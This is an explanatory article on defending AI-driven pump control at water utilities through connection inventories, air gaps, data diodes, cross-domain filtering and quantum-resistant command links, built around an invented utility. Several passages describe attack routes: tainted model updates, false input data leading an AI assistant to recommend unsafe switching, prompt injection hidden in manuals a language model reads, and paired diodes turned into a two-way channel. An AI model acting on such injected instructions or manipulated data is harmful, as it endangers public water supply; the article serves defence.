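# Isolating AI control systems with air gaps and quantum-resistant command links

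## What the defence consists of and what it is meant to stop

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. Waterworks, power stations and factories depend on it, as do the heating and door locks in ordinary office blocks. The main difference from office computing is that a fault can cause physical harm. A wrong command to a pump or valve can burst a water main or let dirty groundwater seep into the supply. For decades, operators ran this equipment on fixed logic that engineers wrote by hand. Many now add machine-learning models, and some of these models change what the equipment does.

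In an AI control system, an AI model issues or advises on commands to physical equipment such as pumps, breakers or valves. This is different from "AI control", a branch of safety research on restraining AI models that may work against their developers.

Water utilities have an obvious motive to use such systems, because pumping and treatment use a lot of electricity. The Bangalore Water Supply and Sewerage Board spends close to 70 per cent of its revenue on power, according to Deccan Herald's *AI tools at sewage plant helps cut down power consumption by 25%*. At one of its sewage plants, the board installed an AI tool to control the blowers that force oxygen into the sewage. Blowers in a conventional plant run constantly because they cannot gauge how much oxygen the sewage needs. The tool calculates this and runs the blowers only when needed, which produced the 25 per cent saving. The board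 also has a pump-monitoring system at 78 pumping stations, described in Deccan Herald's *BWSSB AI Water Pumping*. That system is closer to advisory. It flags pumps that draw too much power, and the board replaces them.

Research prototypes give AI more control. In *WaterAdmin* (2026), AI agents run a simulated 97-node water network by operating four pumps and valves on four major pipelines, and they can run each pump at 0.3 to 3 times its base speed. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes the same shift across industry, from dashboards that show what is happening to software that starts corrective actions itself.

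### Where the model sits

Who can reach an AI model depends on where it sits in the plant's network. Plant networks are usually described with the Purdue model, which sorts devices into levels from 0 to 5 by their distance from the physical process. The table is based on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued jointly with security agencies from six other countries.

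| Level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valve actuators | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervisory software and operator screens for one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
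| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and AI agents working on exported data |

An AI control system spans several levels. The model needs past readings from level 3 and more computing power than a PLC usually has, and a vendor may host part of it in a cloud service outside the plant. Its output must reach level 1. The system therefore connects levels that engineers had deliberately separated, and CISA warns that this can open new attack paths from the internet. Some OT devices now ship with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

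The same guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. A model may also respond too slowly for a process that needs correcting many times a second. The model therefore commonly chooses a setpoint, which is a target value such as a pump speed or a pressure, and the PLC makes the rapid corrections needed to hold it.

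### Three moves against the attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter or influence it. Every connection adds the port that accepts it, the software behind that port, the accounts that may use it, and whoever runs the other end. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, links the size of this surface to the number of assets at the network's edge. That edge is hard to find in OT; an unsecured radio link inside a plant, for example, may be part of it without appearing on any diagram.

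Attackers' use of AI has strengthened the case for a small attack surface. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that intruders now use AI agents to automate stages of an attack, with critical infrastructure among the victims. The agents exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and at more organisations. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues that a small utility could once hope to escape close attention because skilled human attackers were scarce and went after valuable targets. Agents are cheap enough to examine everyone. Because deciding to shut down a production system can take an hour however quickly the alarm comes, Roth would require a justification for every port, long-lived credential and vendor integration.

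The defence applies that thinking in three steps. First, the operator cuts the AI's connections to outside networks. A removed connection needs no patches or passwords, and attackers cannot exploit it even through flaws that nobody has found yet. No filter on the same connection could protect as well. However, the operator also loses whatever the connection carried.

The second part of the defence is to isolate the AI subsystem, which consists of the model, the computer it runs on and the data it reads. Full isolation means an air gap, where the subsystem has no network connection to the outside and data crosses only by deliberate physical transfer, such as a technician carrying a drive. This is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over a machine on the business network from reaching the model through it. It is also meant to stop an attacker who has compromised the model's computer from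 sending stolen data out or instructions in over a network.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure, uses "bounded deployment" for an AI system with deliberate limits on its authority, its connectivity and how far any damage it does can spread. An air gap limits connectivity, but a model behind one can still have the authority to stop every pump in a town. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a move among some practitioners from treating the gap as something a network either has or lacks to treating isolation as an objective that other controls can also serve.

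An isolated model still has to send commands to the pumps, so the third measure gives those commands their own path. This path is a virtual private network (VPN) tunnel, an encrypted and authenticated connection that carries private traffic over another network. Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. The tunnel is also out-of-band, meaning separate from the network that carries ordinary traffic. If the pump controllers accept commands only from the tunnel, an intruder on the ordinary network cannot forge or change a command, and must attack the tunnel or the machines at its two ends. The protection depends mostly on this condition, because adding a tunnel without closing the old paths makes the attack surface larger.

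The second and third moves also conflict. Marin Ivezic, founder of the consulting firm Applied Quantum, points out in *Air-Gapped Encryption* that a system with a genuine air gap has no traffic in transit to protect. Combining the two makes sense only if the gap separates the AI subsystem from the outside world and the tunnel connects the subsystem to the equipment. This separation holds if the tunnel runs over a utility's own fibre. If it runs over a telephone company's network, the AI subsystem is again connected to an outside network, and cryptography protects it rather than a gap.

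Operators can skip the third move, securing the command link, if the model only advises and a person enters the setpoints, because there is then no such link. CISA and its partners prefer a similar arrangement, in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system but the AI system has no standing access to the plant.

### What "quantum-verified" can mean

Most VPNs agree the secret keys for their tunnels using mathematics that a large enough quantum computer could break, so a utility that installs equipment meant to last decades may want stronger protection. The phrase "quantum-verified VPN" suggests such protection but has no fixed technical meaning, and "quantum-verified" is not among the established terms in Ivezic's *Quantum-Safe vs Quantum-Resistant vs Post-Quantum*. The US standards institute NIST uses "post-quantum", the US National Security Agency uses "quantum-resistant", and the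 European standards body ETSI uses "quantum-safe".

The term "quantum-resistant command link" could refer to post-quantum cryptography (PQC), quantum key distribution (QKD), or both together. PQC is ordinary software cryptography based on problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. In QKD, two parties create a shared key by sending quantum states of light, a method that reveals eavesdropping. Better-established labels are hardly more precise. Alia, Huang and colleagues (2024) use "quantum-safe" to mean QKD in *100 Gbps Quantum-safe IPsec VPN Tunnels over 46 km Deployed Fiber*, and *Real-Time VPN Traffic over ETSI GS QKD 014 Key Delivery* (2026) likewise describes a VPN that takes its keys from QKD equipment. In *PQC-Enhanced QKD Networks*, Spooren, Neuhold and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods by running a PQC key exchange inside tunnels that QKD protects.

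Wang's *A Quantum Good Authentication Protocol* (2025) seems to be the closest formal proposal by name. It pairs a quantum channel for keys with a post-quantum signature. Among commercial products, Phio TX accepts keys from either quantum or post-quantum technology (Help Net Security, *Quantum Xchange expands Phio TX platform*). Buyers could misread its term "out-of-band", which refers to how a second key travels, not to a separate path for commands.

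"Verified" can also be misread, more seriously, to mean that a command is safe. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) and quantum key distribution (QKD) protect keys and messages, but neither checks what a message tells a pump to do, so an instruction to run every pump dry would pass through a perfect quantum-resistant tunnel as easily as a sensible one.

### An invented water utility

The three moves are easier to judge with an example, so consider an invented utility that supplies a town from 12 pumping stations. Every 15 minutes, an AI model proposes a pump setpoint for each station, for a total of 1,152 proposals a day. The model is designed to keep the storage tanks between their upper and lower limits while doing as much of the pumping as possible when electricity is cheap.

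*A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler for the same problem, evaluated on a model of the real network in Randers, a medium-sized Danish town. The scheduler plans ahead from demand forecasts. Because forecasts can be wrong, it looks for a policy that keeps the system within its limits for any error inside bounds estimated beforehand. The invented utility also needs forecasts to plan ahead. Its model reads the weather because heat raises demand, and the tariff because it sets the cost of meeting that demand.

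In all, the model has six connections.

| Connection | What crosses it | Direction | Far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor history | Past flows, pressures and tank levels | To the model | The plant's historian (level 3) |
| Weather and tariff feed | Forecasts and electricity prices | To the model | Services on the internet |
| Vendor cloud | Model updates one way, performance data the other | Both | The AI vendor |
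| Remote support | Login sessions for troubleshooting | Both | The vendor's engineers |
| Setpoint writes | Target speeds and pressures | From the model | Pump controllers (level 1) |
| Dashboard | Charts and cost figures for managers | From the model | The business network (level 4) |

Sensor history and setpoint writes stay inside the control network. The other four leave it, and utility staff could reasonably justify each one.

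### Five kinds of compromise

A compromise here is anything that leads the system to issue or accept harmful commands, whether or not an attacker causes it. Five kinds cover most of what could go wrong at the hypothetical utility. They are partly based on the work of Thapa and colleagues, who trace how problems enter critical infrastructure through data, models and suppliers as well as through the network.

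- An outside intruder breaks in over a network connection. Water utilities in at least seven US states have reported incidents to the FBI since late July 2026, and Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simple pattern: attackers reached PLCs exposed to the internet, changed their addresses and passwords, and so locked the operators out. In WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, intruders already inside a Mexican utility's office network used commercial AI models to look for a way through to its control systems, and failed. All three moves aim squarely at this kind.

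- Someone uses stolen operator or vendor credentials. The thief does not need to break anything, because the remote-support connection admits whoever holds the vendor's password. Cutting that connection removes the opportunity. The command tunnel helps less, since it proves which device or key sent a command and cannot tell whose hands are on the keyboard.

- A tainted update or component arrives inside something the utility chose to install. In the example it could come as a new version of the model from the vendor cloud. With the cloud connection gone the utility still needs updates, and its own technician may then carry the bad one across the gap on a drive. The supplier may also have sent it to many other customers, so that utilities with no link to one another fail in the same way.

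- An attacker manipulates the input data and leaves the model alone. A false price or tank level goes in, and a harmful setpoint comes out of a model that is working exactly as its designers intended. Thapa and colleagues give a power-grid version, in which an adversary tampers with a source that an AI assistant consults, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it. A scheduler like the one for Randers allows for honest forecasting errors within set bounds, but an attacker has no reason to respect those bounds.

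- The model itself behaves wrongly, with no attacker anywhere. CISA lists drift, in which a model loses accuracy as conditions move away from its training data, and hallucination, in which it produces something plausible and false. Suppose a new housing estate doubles evening demand in one district and the model, trained on earlier years, lets the district's tank run low. Air-gapping the model would not change its proposal. The tunnel would deliver the bad setpoint promptly, with valid proof that it came from the right machine.

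## Deciding which of the AI's connections to cut

An operator cannot cut a connection it does not know about, so the work starts with an inventory. The invented utility has a list of its six connections, but real utilities often have no such list. CISA reported that attackers hit more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July 2026, typically through PLCs wired directly to a cellular modem, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. Contractors often install these modems, sometimes without documenting them. The security firm Securin studied 236 suppliers of water equipment, and its chief executive said in TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* that attackers get in "through equipment nobody knew was connected".

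### Finding every connection

*CI Fortify* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners on isolating vital systems, tells operators to record every connection between the control network and anything else, including office systems, the internet, cloud services, other utilities, and routine and emergency vendor access. For each connection, operators should record who owns the systems at either end, which third party provides the link, what data crosses it, how long the plant can manage without it, and whom to call when it fails. They should also note which links run over a phone company's lines, a satellite or a radio, and treat any carrier's service as potentially hostile.

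Network diagrams will not show every connection, so the NCSC advises operators to search for their own devices using tools that index what is reachable from the internet. The search should cover every public address the organisation holds, including those it believes are unused. Staff should treat any device that turns up as at risk until they know why it is there.

A utility that scans only its own addresses will miss a modem on a mobile network, because the modem normally uses an address that belongs to the phone company. TechRadar reports that 791 Rockwell MicroLogix 1400 controllers were still reachable online on 17 November 2026, and that the security firm Forescout found seven in ten exposed units ran over mobile networks. The NCSC suggests arranging for outside providers to share the addresses they use. Someone should also visit each pumping station and open the cabinets to look for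 modems. Radio links need the same physical search because their signals extend beyond the fence, and an attacker near a badly configured link can record the traffic or inject commands.

AI adds two kinds of connections that are easy to overlook. Some purchased equipment has built-in AI that may contact a cloud service. Staff may also use AI tools without approval or any record, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. For example, an engineer who pastes pump settings into a public chatbot to diagnose a fault sends operational data to a third party over a connection that no network diagram shows.

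The Australian Signals Directorate lists login directories, name lookup, clock synchronisation, shared storage and backups as services that control networks often borrow from office networks. If technicians log in to the AI model's computer with accounts held on the business network, cutting the link to that network may lock them out of the machine they meant to protect. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice from WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing body, advises members to find and remove such dependencies before they need to isolate anything.

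### Writing the case for each connection

The NCSC and its partners want a written business case for every new or existing connection into OT. The six questions it should answer are below, with answers for the invented utility's vendor cloud link.

- **Requirement.** Does the plant need the connection, and for what? The model needs the cloud to receive new versions. It does not need the cloud to choose a setpoint.
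- **Business benefit.** The utility gets fresher models, and a vendor who may notice when the forecasts go wrong.
- **Risk tolerance.** The utility might accept a month of higher electricity bills, but not an outsider who can change the software that commands its pumps. The NCSC advises writing such limits down as thresholds, so that later reviews have something to measure against.
- **Potential impacts.** An intruder at the vendor could swap the model for one that drains the tanks.
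- **Introduced dependencies.** If the software checks its licence online whenever it starts, an internet failure could leave it unable to restart.
- **Senior accountability.** One named manager at the utility owns the risk. "The vendor" is not an answer.

The same questions apply to the AI itself. CISA advises operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they adopt AI. A timer that fills the tanks overnight, when power is cheap, needs no outside connections. The AI is justified only if it saves enough more than the timer to outweigh the risk it adds.

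The question of what depends on a connection is the easiest to answer badly, because people tend to imagine a short outage. A harder test is to ask what would stop if the connection were gone for three months. The Australian Signals Directorate's target, reported in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, is for operators to be able to run essential services for that long while fully disconnected.

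The July cyberattacks on U.S. water utilities are good evidence that small water systems can survive a brief loss of automation. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, a pump at the treatment plant stopped, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept running by hand. The attacks are much weaker evidence that a small system could run this way into a third month, when the same few people would still be working the pumps.

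After writing down the answers, the operator chooses one of four options for each connection. The operator cuts the connection if the plant runs without it and the benefit is small or available some other way. If the connection is useful for data that moves in one direction, the operator makes it one-way. If an outsider must interact with something inside, the operator relays the session through a broker, an intermediate machine in a buffer network, and opens that route only when someone needs it. The operator keeps a connection as it is only when the system cannot work without it and both ends are inside the control network.

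### Pushing data out to the AI

Many AI uses need data from the plant but don't need to control it. For these, CISA prefers a push-based architecture, which sends data out of the plant without allowing standing access back in.

The NCSC describes a design in which the historian stays inside the control network and copies its contents, in one direction only, to a second historian in the buffer network. Dashboards, analysts and AI models must prove their identity before querying the copy, and nothing outside the control network opens a connection to the original. An intruder who takes over the AI system can therefore reach old readings but has no route to equipment such as pumps.

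The NCSC wants every connection to start from inside the control network, so that the boundary has no port open to incoming connections. But an ordinary connection also carries replies, so data can still come in. If a machine inside the plant downloads a file from the vendor's server, the server still determines what is in the file. Only hardware such as a data diode, which physically lets data pass one way, rules out a reply.

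Pushing data out does not protect the data itself. CISA warns that pressures and flow rates can reveal how an organisation operates, and that a model trained on them may retain that information for longer than intended. Network diagrams and control logic are even more valuable to an attacker and stay useful for years. An operator should send the AI only the readings it needs, and no engineering files.

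CISA's questions for vendors help determine whether a push-based design is possible. They cover whether the product can run on the operator's premises, or at least without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. They also cover where the vendor hosts the model, whether the operator can switch off the AI features, and whether the vendor will train on the plant's data. CISA wants the answers in the contract. If a vendor's pump controller stops working whenever it loses its connection to the cloud, the operator should learn this before buying it.

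### Where the model should run

A push-based design suits a model that gives advice, but the invented utility's model issues setpoints, which have to get back into the plant. A person could read each one off a screen and type it in, but at 10 seconds apiece the 1,152 daily proposals would take more than three hours, spread around the clock. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, each covering several roles. So the utility either asks the model for far fewer setpoints or gives it a direct path to the controllers. If it gives the model a direct path, the model's location matters a great deal.

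| | Vendor's cloud | Business network | Inside the control network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | The internet link, the vendor's staff and systems, and services shared with other customers | Office computers, email and anyone who breaks into them | Whatever staff carry or let in, though a tampered model then sits next to the controllers |
| Delay | Varies with the internet link, and commands stop if it fails | Short, but an office outage can stop commands | Shortest |
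| Updating | The vendor can change the model at any time | Easy, over the internet | Slow, because staff carry in and test each version |
| Outside data | Directly available | Directly available | Missing unless the utility brings it in |

For pump scheduling, losing the link altogether is a bigger worry than delay. The hypothetical utility's model acts every 15 minutes, so a five-second wait for a distant server would use less than 1 per cent of the interval. CISA's planning assumption is that third-party connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the OT network, according to *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

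The business network is probably the worst of the three choices for a model that issues commands, although it looks like a compromise between the other two. The NCSC says that analytics and business systems should observe the plant and have no direct control over it. A model on the business network that writes setpoints breaks this rule, and gives anyone who gets into the office network access to a machine that can control the pumps. An ordinary office outage can also interrupt pumping.

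The vendor's cloud brings a different problem. Thapa and colleagues say that a shared model, cloud service or update can make many operators fail together. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Of the sources in their survey, 157 bear on new AI capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 on failures that spread between systems. They add that these counts measure how much people have written, not how often things go wrong.

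A recent breach that did not involve AI shows the risk of relying on one supplier. Attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control technology to water utilities. One security executive quoted by SC Media said the stolen material included system designs and customer-specific configurations. Cutting every connection to Micro-Comm the week before would not have protected a customer, because the supplier already held the files.

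Thapa and colleagues also find that much AI security research assumes conditions operators do not have. Researchers can often inspect the model and its data, and they can repeat their experiments. Operators get a sealed product with little information about where its parts came from, and a waterworks runs continuously, so it has few chances to test anything. Tools for listing an AI product's components are immature, so even a cooperative vendor may give an incomplete list. Since the utility cannot look inside the model, the most useful thing it can control is when the model changes. A model on the utility's own server changes only when staff install a new version, which they can hold back for a few weeks while they run it against old data and see whether other customers report trouble.

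For these reasons the invented utility puts its model inside the control network.

### Verdicts for the water utility

| Connection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor history | Keep | The model cannot plan without tank levels, and both ends are inside the control network |
| Weather and tariff feed | Make one-way, inward | The model needs the numbers and nothing else from the internet |
| Vendor cloud | Cut | The model runs without it, and staff can carry updates in |
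| Remote support | Cut | Repairs to the model can wait for a visit |
| Setpoint writes | Keep, on a separate link | The system exists to send these commands |
| Dashboard | Make one-way, outward | Managers need the charts and have no need to reach the model |

The two connections that stay should lose any permissions they do not use. The model can have read-only access to the historian. On the command side, it needs permission to write 12 setpoints, one for each station, but not to reprogram a controller.

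The weather and tariff feed is difficult to cut because the AI uses it to plan each day. A day's plan needs perhaps 24 hourly temperatures and 24 hourly prices. A machine in the buffer network can fetch the feed and pass only those 48 numbers inward. That leaves very little room for malicious code, but a plausible false price can still get through, and the utility no longer has a strict air gap. If it wants one, an operator can type in the numbers each morning, which is tedious but feasible. If the utility pays fixed day and night rates, only the temperatures are needed.

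Whether to cut remote support is a closer decision than the table suggests. Cutting it is acceptable because the town does not depend on the model. If the model breaks, the pumps return to their old schedule and the utility pays more for electricity until an engineer arrives. A utility whose vendor is a day's travel away might reasonably choose a broker instead and open the route only during repairs. Support for the pump controllers would need a separate decision, since a fault there can stop the water.

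The cuts shrink the attack surface from four inbound network paths to one. A path is inbound if something from outside the control network can use it to reach the model or the controllers. The original four are the weather and tariff feed, the vendor cloud, remote support, and the dashboard, which counts because a manager's browser has to send a request in before any chart comes out. Only the feed of 48 numbers remains. The improvement is larger than the count suggests, because two of the original paths let an outsider log in or install software and the remaining one allows neither. However, the utility has gained a physical path, the drive that carries updates.

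The count is right only if the inventory is complete. If each of the 12 stations also has its own cellular modem with a public address, the utility started with 16 inbound paths and still has 13. Its work on the AI would not have closed the modem paths, which are the kind that attackers used in July. For such modems, CISA advises putting all necessary remote access behind a central gateway, firewall or VPN so that nobody outside can connect directly to a controller.

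### What the cuts cost

Patches will arrive later once the system is isolated. The Australian Signals Directorate lists this first among the risks of isolated systems, and warns that the machine that checks removable drives for malicious code may also miss updates, just when staff rely on drives the most. The change is smaller for the controllers. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for the city of Waco, Texas, told NPR that they cannot receive updates on demand anyway, because the manufacturer has to certify each fix. The model's server runs more ordinary software and will fall behind faster.

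The model will also become outdated. If the utility installs a new version every three months, a fix that the vendor finishes the day after a visit waits almost the whole quarter. Without the cloud link, the vendor no longer sees the performance data, so nobody outside the utility will notice if a new housing estate has made the demand forecasts less accurate. Staff can compare the forecasts with actual demand using the flow readings in the historian, but they have to remember to do it.

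A contractor who monitored the network's security remotely likewise loses access. The utility can restore some of this monitoring by sending its logs out through the same one-way route as the dashboard. The contractor can then raise an alarm but cannot log in to fix the cause.

Cutting remote links also means more driving to sites. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026) explains that small utilities wanted these links so that one employee could watch a distant pump or get an alarm at night, and a vendor could diagnose a fault without visiting. Some of this can continue after the cuts, because an alarm only has to travel outward, but remote diagnosis cannot. The NCSC advises operators to check their support contracts, because a contract written for remote help may not cover an engineer on site.

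Connections also take work to maintain. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, who has 28 years in the field, told NPR that he loves technology but has purposely kept remote access out of his own wastewater system because updating and securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. At a utility with two technicians, a remote link saves them site visits, but they also have to spend part of their working week maintaining it.

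## Building the gap and moving data across it

Under the verdicts, the water utility needs to build two one-way links and, without the vendor's cloud, find a safe way to bring in new versions of the model. A link can be made one-way with anything from a firewall rule to a fibre that has no transmitter at one end, and an attacker can undo some of these methods far more easily than others.

### Degrees of separation

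The NCSC wants at least an access control list between any two zones of a control network. The list specifies which addresses and ports may exchange traffic, and a router or switch checks each message against it separately. A stateful firewall also tracks open connections, so it can admit a reply to a request from inside and block the same message if there was no request. Deep packet inspection examines the contents of messages, so the firewall can allow a request to read a pressure and block a request to change it. The firewall has to decrypt encrypted traffic before inspecting it, so anyone who takes over the firewall can read and alter whatever passes through.

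All of these are software rules. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) sorts one-way channels by what enforces the direction. A firewall rule does not meet the paper's definition of a one-way channel. A network connection with outgoing traffic switched off meets it only while the software works correctly, because the hardware can still transmit. A hardware diode meets it whatever the software does. The table combines this ranking with the NCSC's filters, from weakest to strongest.

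| Separation | What an attacker needs to cross it |
|---|---|
| Access control list | Control of any machine on the list, or a mistake in the list |
| Firewall that inspects contents | A harmful message that fits the rules, or a flaw in the firewall |
| Broker, opened on request | A stolen login or a flaw in the broker, while the route is open |
| Software setting that blocks one direction | Administrator access to the device, which can turn the blocked direction back on |
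| Hardware diode pointing inward | A harmful message that works without any reply |
| Hardware diode pointing outward | Someone on site to rewire it, or another way in |
| No cable | Someone on site, or a tampered drive that staff carry in |

A diode can be better than having no cable. NCC Group markets its Fox DataDiode as more secure than an air gap, on the grounds that people make mistakes when they extract, clean and carry data by hand. This is a seller's claim, but it is plausible for data going out. If staff take a weekly report to the office on a drive, they usually bring the drive back, and an outward diode ends those trips. The claim is weaker for data coming in. An inward diode accepts whatever the far machine sends, all day, whereas the utility's update drive crosses about four times a year and staff can examine it first.

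### How a data diode enforces direction

An early one-way link came out of arms control. Curt Nilsen, a department manager at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted to make unclassified monitoring data available to people on both classified and unclassified systems. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, Nilsen sent the data with an LED and received it with a photodetector. The receiving end had no light source, so no software there could send data back over the link.

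Current products work the same way. A certification document collected by sec-certs describes a diode built from two customised optical modules. The sending module contains only a transmitter, and the receiving module contains only a sensor. Buyers should read the certificate closely, because the evaluators did not certify the web page for configuring the device or the part that handles files. The certificate therefore supports the claim that light travels one way, but not that the whole device is secure.

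Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* points out that clipping the return wire on a pair of serial cables would make a crude diode. Getting ordinary software to work across one is harder. Most network software uses TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges the data it gets and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. With no return path, the sender receives no acknowledgments and stops trying. UDP, a simpler protocol, sends messages without waiting for an answer, and OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists it as able to cross a diode directly.

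The usual solution is a proxy, a computer that stands in for the distant party, on each side of the fibre. *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* uses "unidirectional gateway" for a diode with these computers attached and keeps "data diode" for the bare one-way device, although sellers often use the terms loosely. At the utility, the outward path for the dashboard would work like this:

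1. The historian opens a normal TCP connection to the sending proxy, which acknowledges the data itself.
2. The sending proxy repackages the data as numbered one-way messages and transmits them through the fibre.
3. The receiving proxy puts the messages in order and notes any missing numbers.
4. The receiving proxy opens its own TCP connection to the dashboard server and delivers the data.

The historian's acknowledgement comes from the machine next to it, so it confirms only that the data reached the near side. If a message is lost in the fibre, the receiving proxy can detect the loss but cannot request another copy. Designers compensate by sending extra copies or adding error-correcting data. If one message in 100 goes missing at random and the sending proxy sends everything three times, all three copies are lost for about one message in a million, or roughly one every 12 days at one message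 a second. Repetition does not help if the receiving machine is switched off, and the sender gets no sign of this, so the receiving side needs an alarm that goes off when messages stop arriving.

### What a diode does not check

A diode's protection depends on its direction. The dashboard's outward diode stops an intruder on the business network from reaching the controllers through it, but it will carry out any confidential data that someone inside feeds into it. The weather feed needs an inward diode, which lets nothing out, so an intruder inside cannot use it to steal data or receive further orders interactively. But a malformed forecast can still crash the program that reads it, and the diode does not block false prices.

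An inward diode makes an attack harder because it blocks replies. An intruder normally probes a machine, learns which software it runs and adjusts. Through the diode, the attack has to work without that feedback. This is a serious obstacle against a custom system, but a smaller one against a commercial product that the attacker can buy and practise on.

Text is especially hard to make safe in this way. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for critical infrastructure, partly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Isolation removes live web pages as a source of such text, but a maintenance manual that arrives through a diode or on a drive can still contain hidden instructions. The utility's pump scheduler reads only numbers, and this risk is a good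 reason to keep it that way.

### Cross-domain solutions

A cross-domain solution adds the checking that a diode lacks. It is a set of controls, backed by hardware at the important points, for one particular data flow between networks with different levels of trust, and it can carry data both ways. *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions* divides the work among three components. One controls which systems may connect, much like a firewall, another checks the content against a policy, and a diode enforces the direction of flow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) lists other common parts, including anti-malware software and detonation chambers, which are isolated machines that open suspicious files to see what happens.

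Hardware can do some of the inspection. Isode, a software company, describes an import diode made by OakDoor that passes data only if it follows a simple, strict format. This protects against malware because a malicious document no longer reaches the other side in its original form. The diode checks only the data's syntax, or layout, so something else has to check its meaning. For the utility's feed, the hardware could require exactly 48 numbers, and software could then reject a temperature of 90 degrees or a price 100 times higher than yesterday's. A price double yesterday's would pass both checks.

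Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC now describes cross-domain as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that each add some confidence in the data as it moves. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against treating it as a single appliance that sits between two networks and removes the risk. The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks, including through unreported flaws, and that would suffer great harm if one succeeded. A small water utility might face that much harm and still lack the staff to run such a pipeline, though its 48-number feed leaves far less to check.

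### Why two opposed diodes can undo each other

Many services need both a request and a reply, but a diode carries data in only one direction. Adding a second diode pointing the other way, with software on the protected side that reads requests and sends replies, allows both. The NCSC's OT guidance calls this an anti-pattern, meaning a common design that brings back the problem it was supposed to solve.

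The weak point is the software between the two diodes, which has to parse every request that arrives through the inward diode. If it has an exploitable flaw, an attacker can send a malformed request that takes control of it. The attacker can then use the outward diode to send results out and the inward diode to deliver the next instruction. Together, the diodes now act as an ordinary two-way connection, with its most exposed component on the trusted side. The NCSC also does not call a single inward diode "cross-domain" if only software on the trusted side makes the content safe. It expects hardware to verify at least the structure of the content.

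The invented utility plans to use an inward diode for the feed and an outward diode for the dashboard, which are safe together only if no single program handles both. The machine that reads the forecasts should have no access to the outward diode, and the dashboard should take a fixed set of figures from the historian. The two paths are still weakly connected, because the prices influence the pump schedule and the schedule's cost appears on the dashboard. An attacker could in principle signal through this connection, but only by changing how the pumps run, a few numbers at a time. Typing the numbers in by hand would close that route too.

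### Bringing a model update into the isolated site

The NCSC uses "contamination" to mean harmful code, data or settings entering a trusted network, and it names software updates as one route. The procedure below draws on *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most advanced AI models, and adapts it to a utility with very few staff.

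1. **Check the signature and hash before opening the file.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. A hash published beside the download proves little, because whoever swaps the file can swap the hash, so the utility should get it another way, perhaps by phoning the vendor. A digital signature is stronger. The vendor creates it with a secret key, and the utility checks it with a matching public key that it stored when it bought the system. This check comes first because a malicious file can attack the program that opens it. Srinivasan and Vasu list flaws in unpacking data and in loading models among the possible routes.

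2. **Scan the file on a separate machine.** Thiergart and colleagues want a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems, where files stay until automated screening clears them and people review what the screening flags. At the utility this could be one standalone computer, connected to neither the office nor the plant. Staff then move the file on a drive that they use for nothing else, since drives have carried malware into isolated sites before. They should also record which version of the scanner cleared the file, so that they can scan it again when a better one comes out.

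3. **Test the model on equipment that controls nothing.** Staff can run the old and new versions side by side on a spare server, using the last 90 days of readings. That gives 103,680 proposals from each version to compare. They should look closely at the largest differences and add some difficult days from earlier years, such as a heatwave or a burst main.

4. **Have two people approve it.** Thiergart and colleagues ask for this on sensitive operations so that one dishonest or deceived employee cannot act alone. Both people should confirm that the hash of the file they are about to install matches the hash of the file that passed the tests. If the utility has only one technician, an operations manager can be the other approver.

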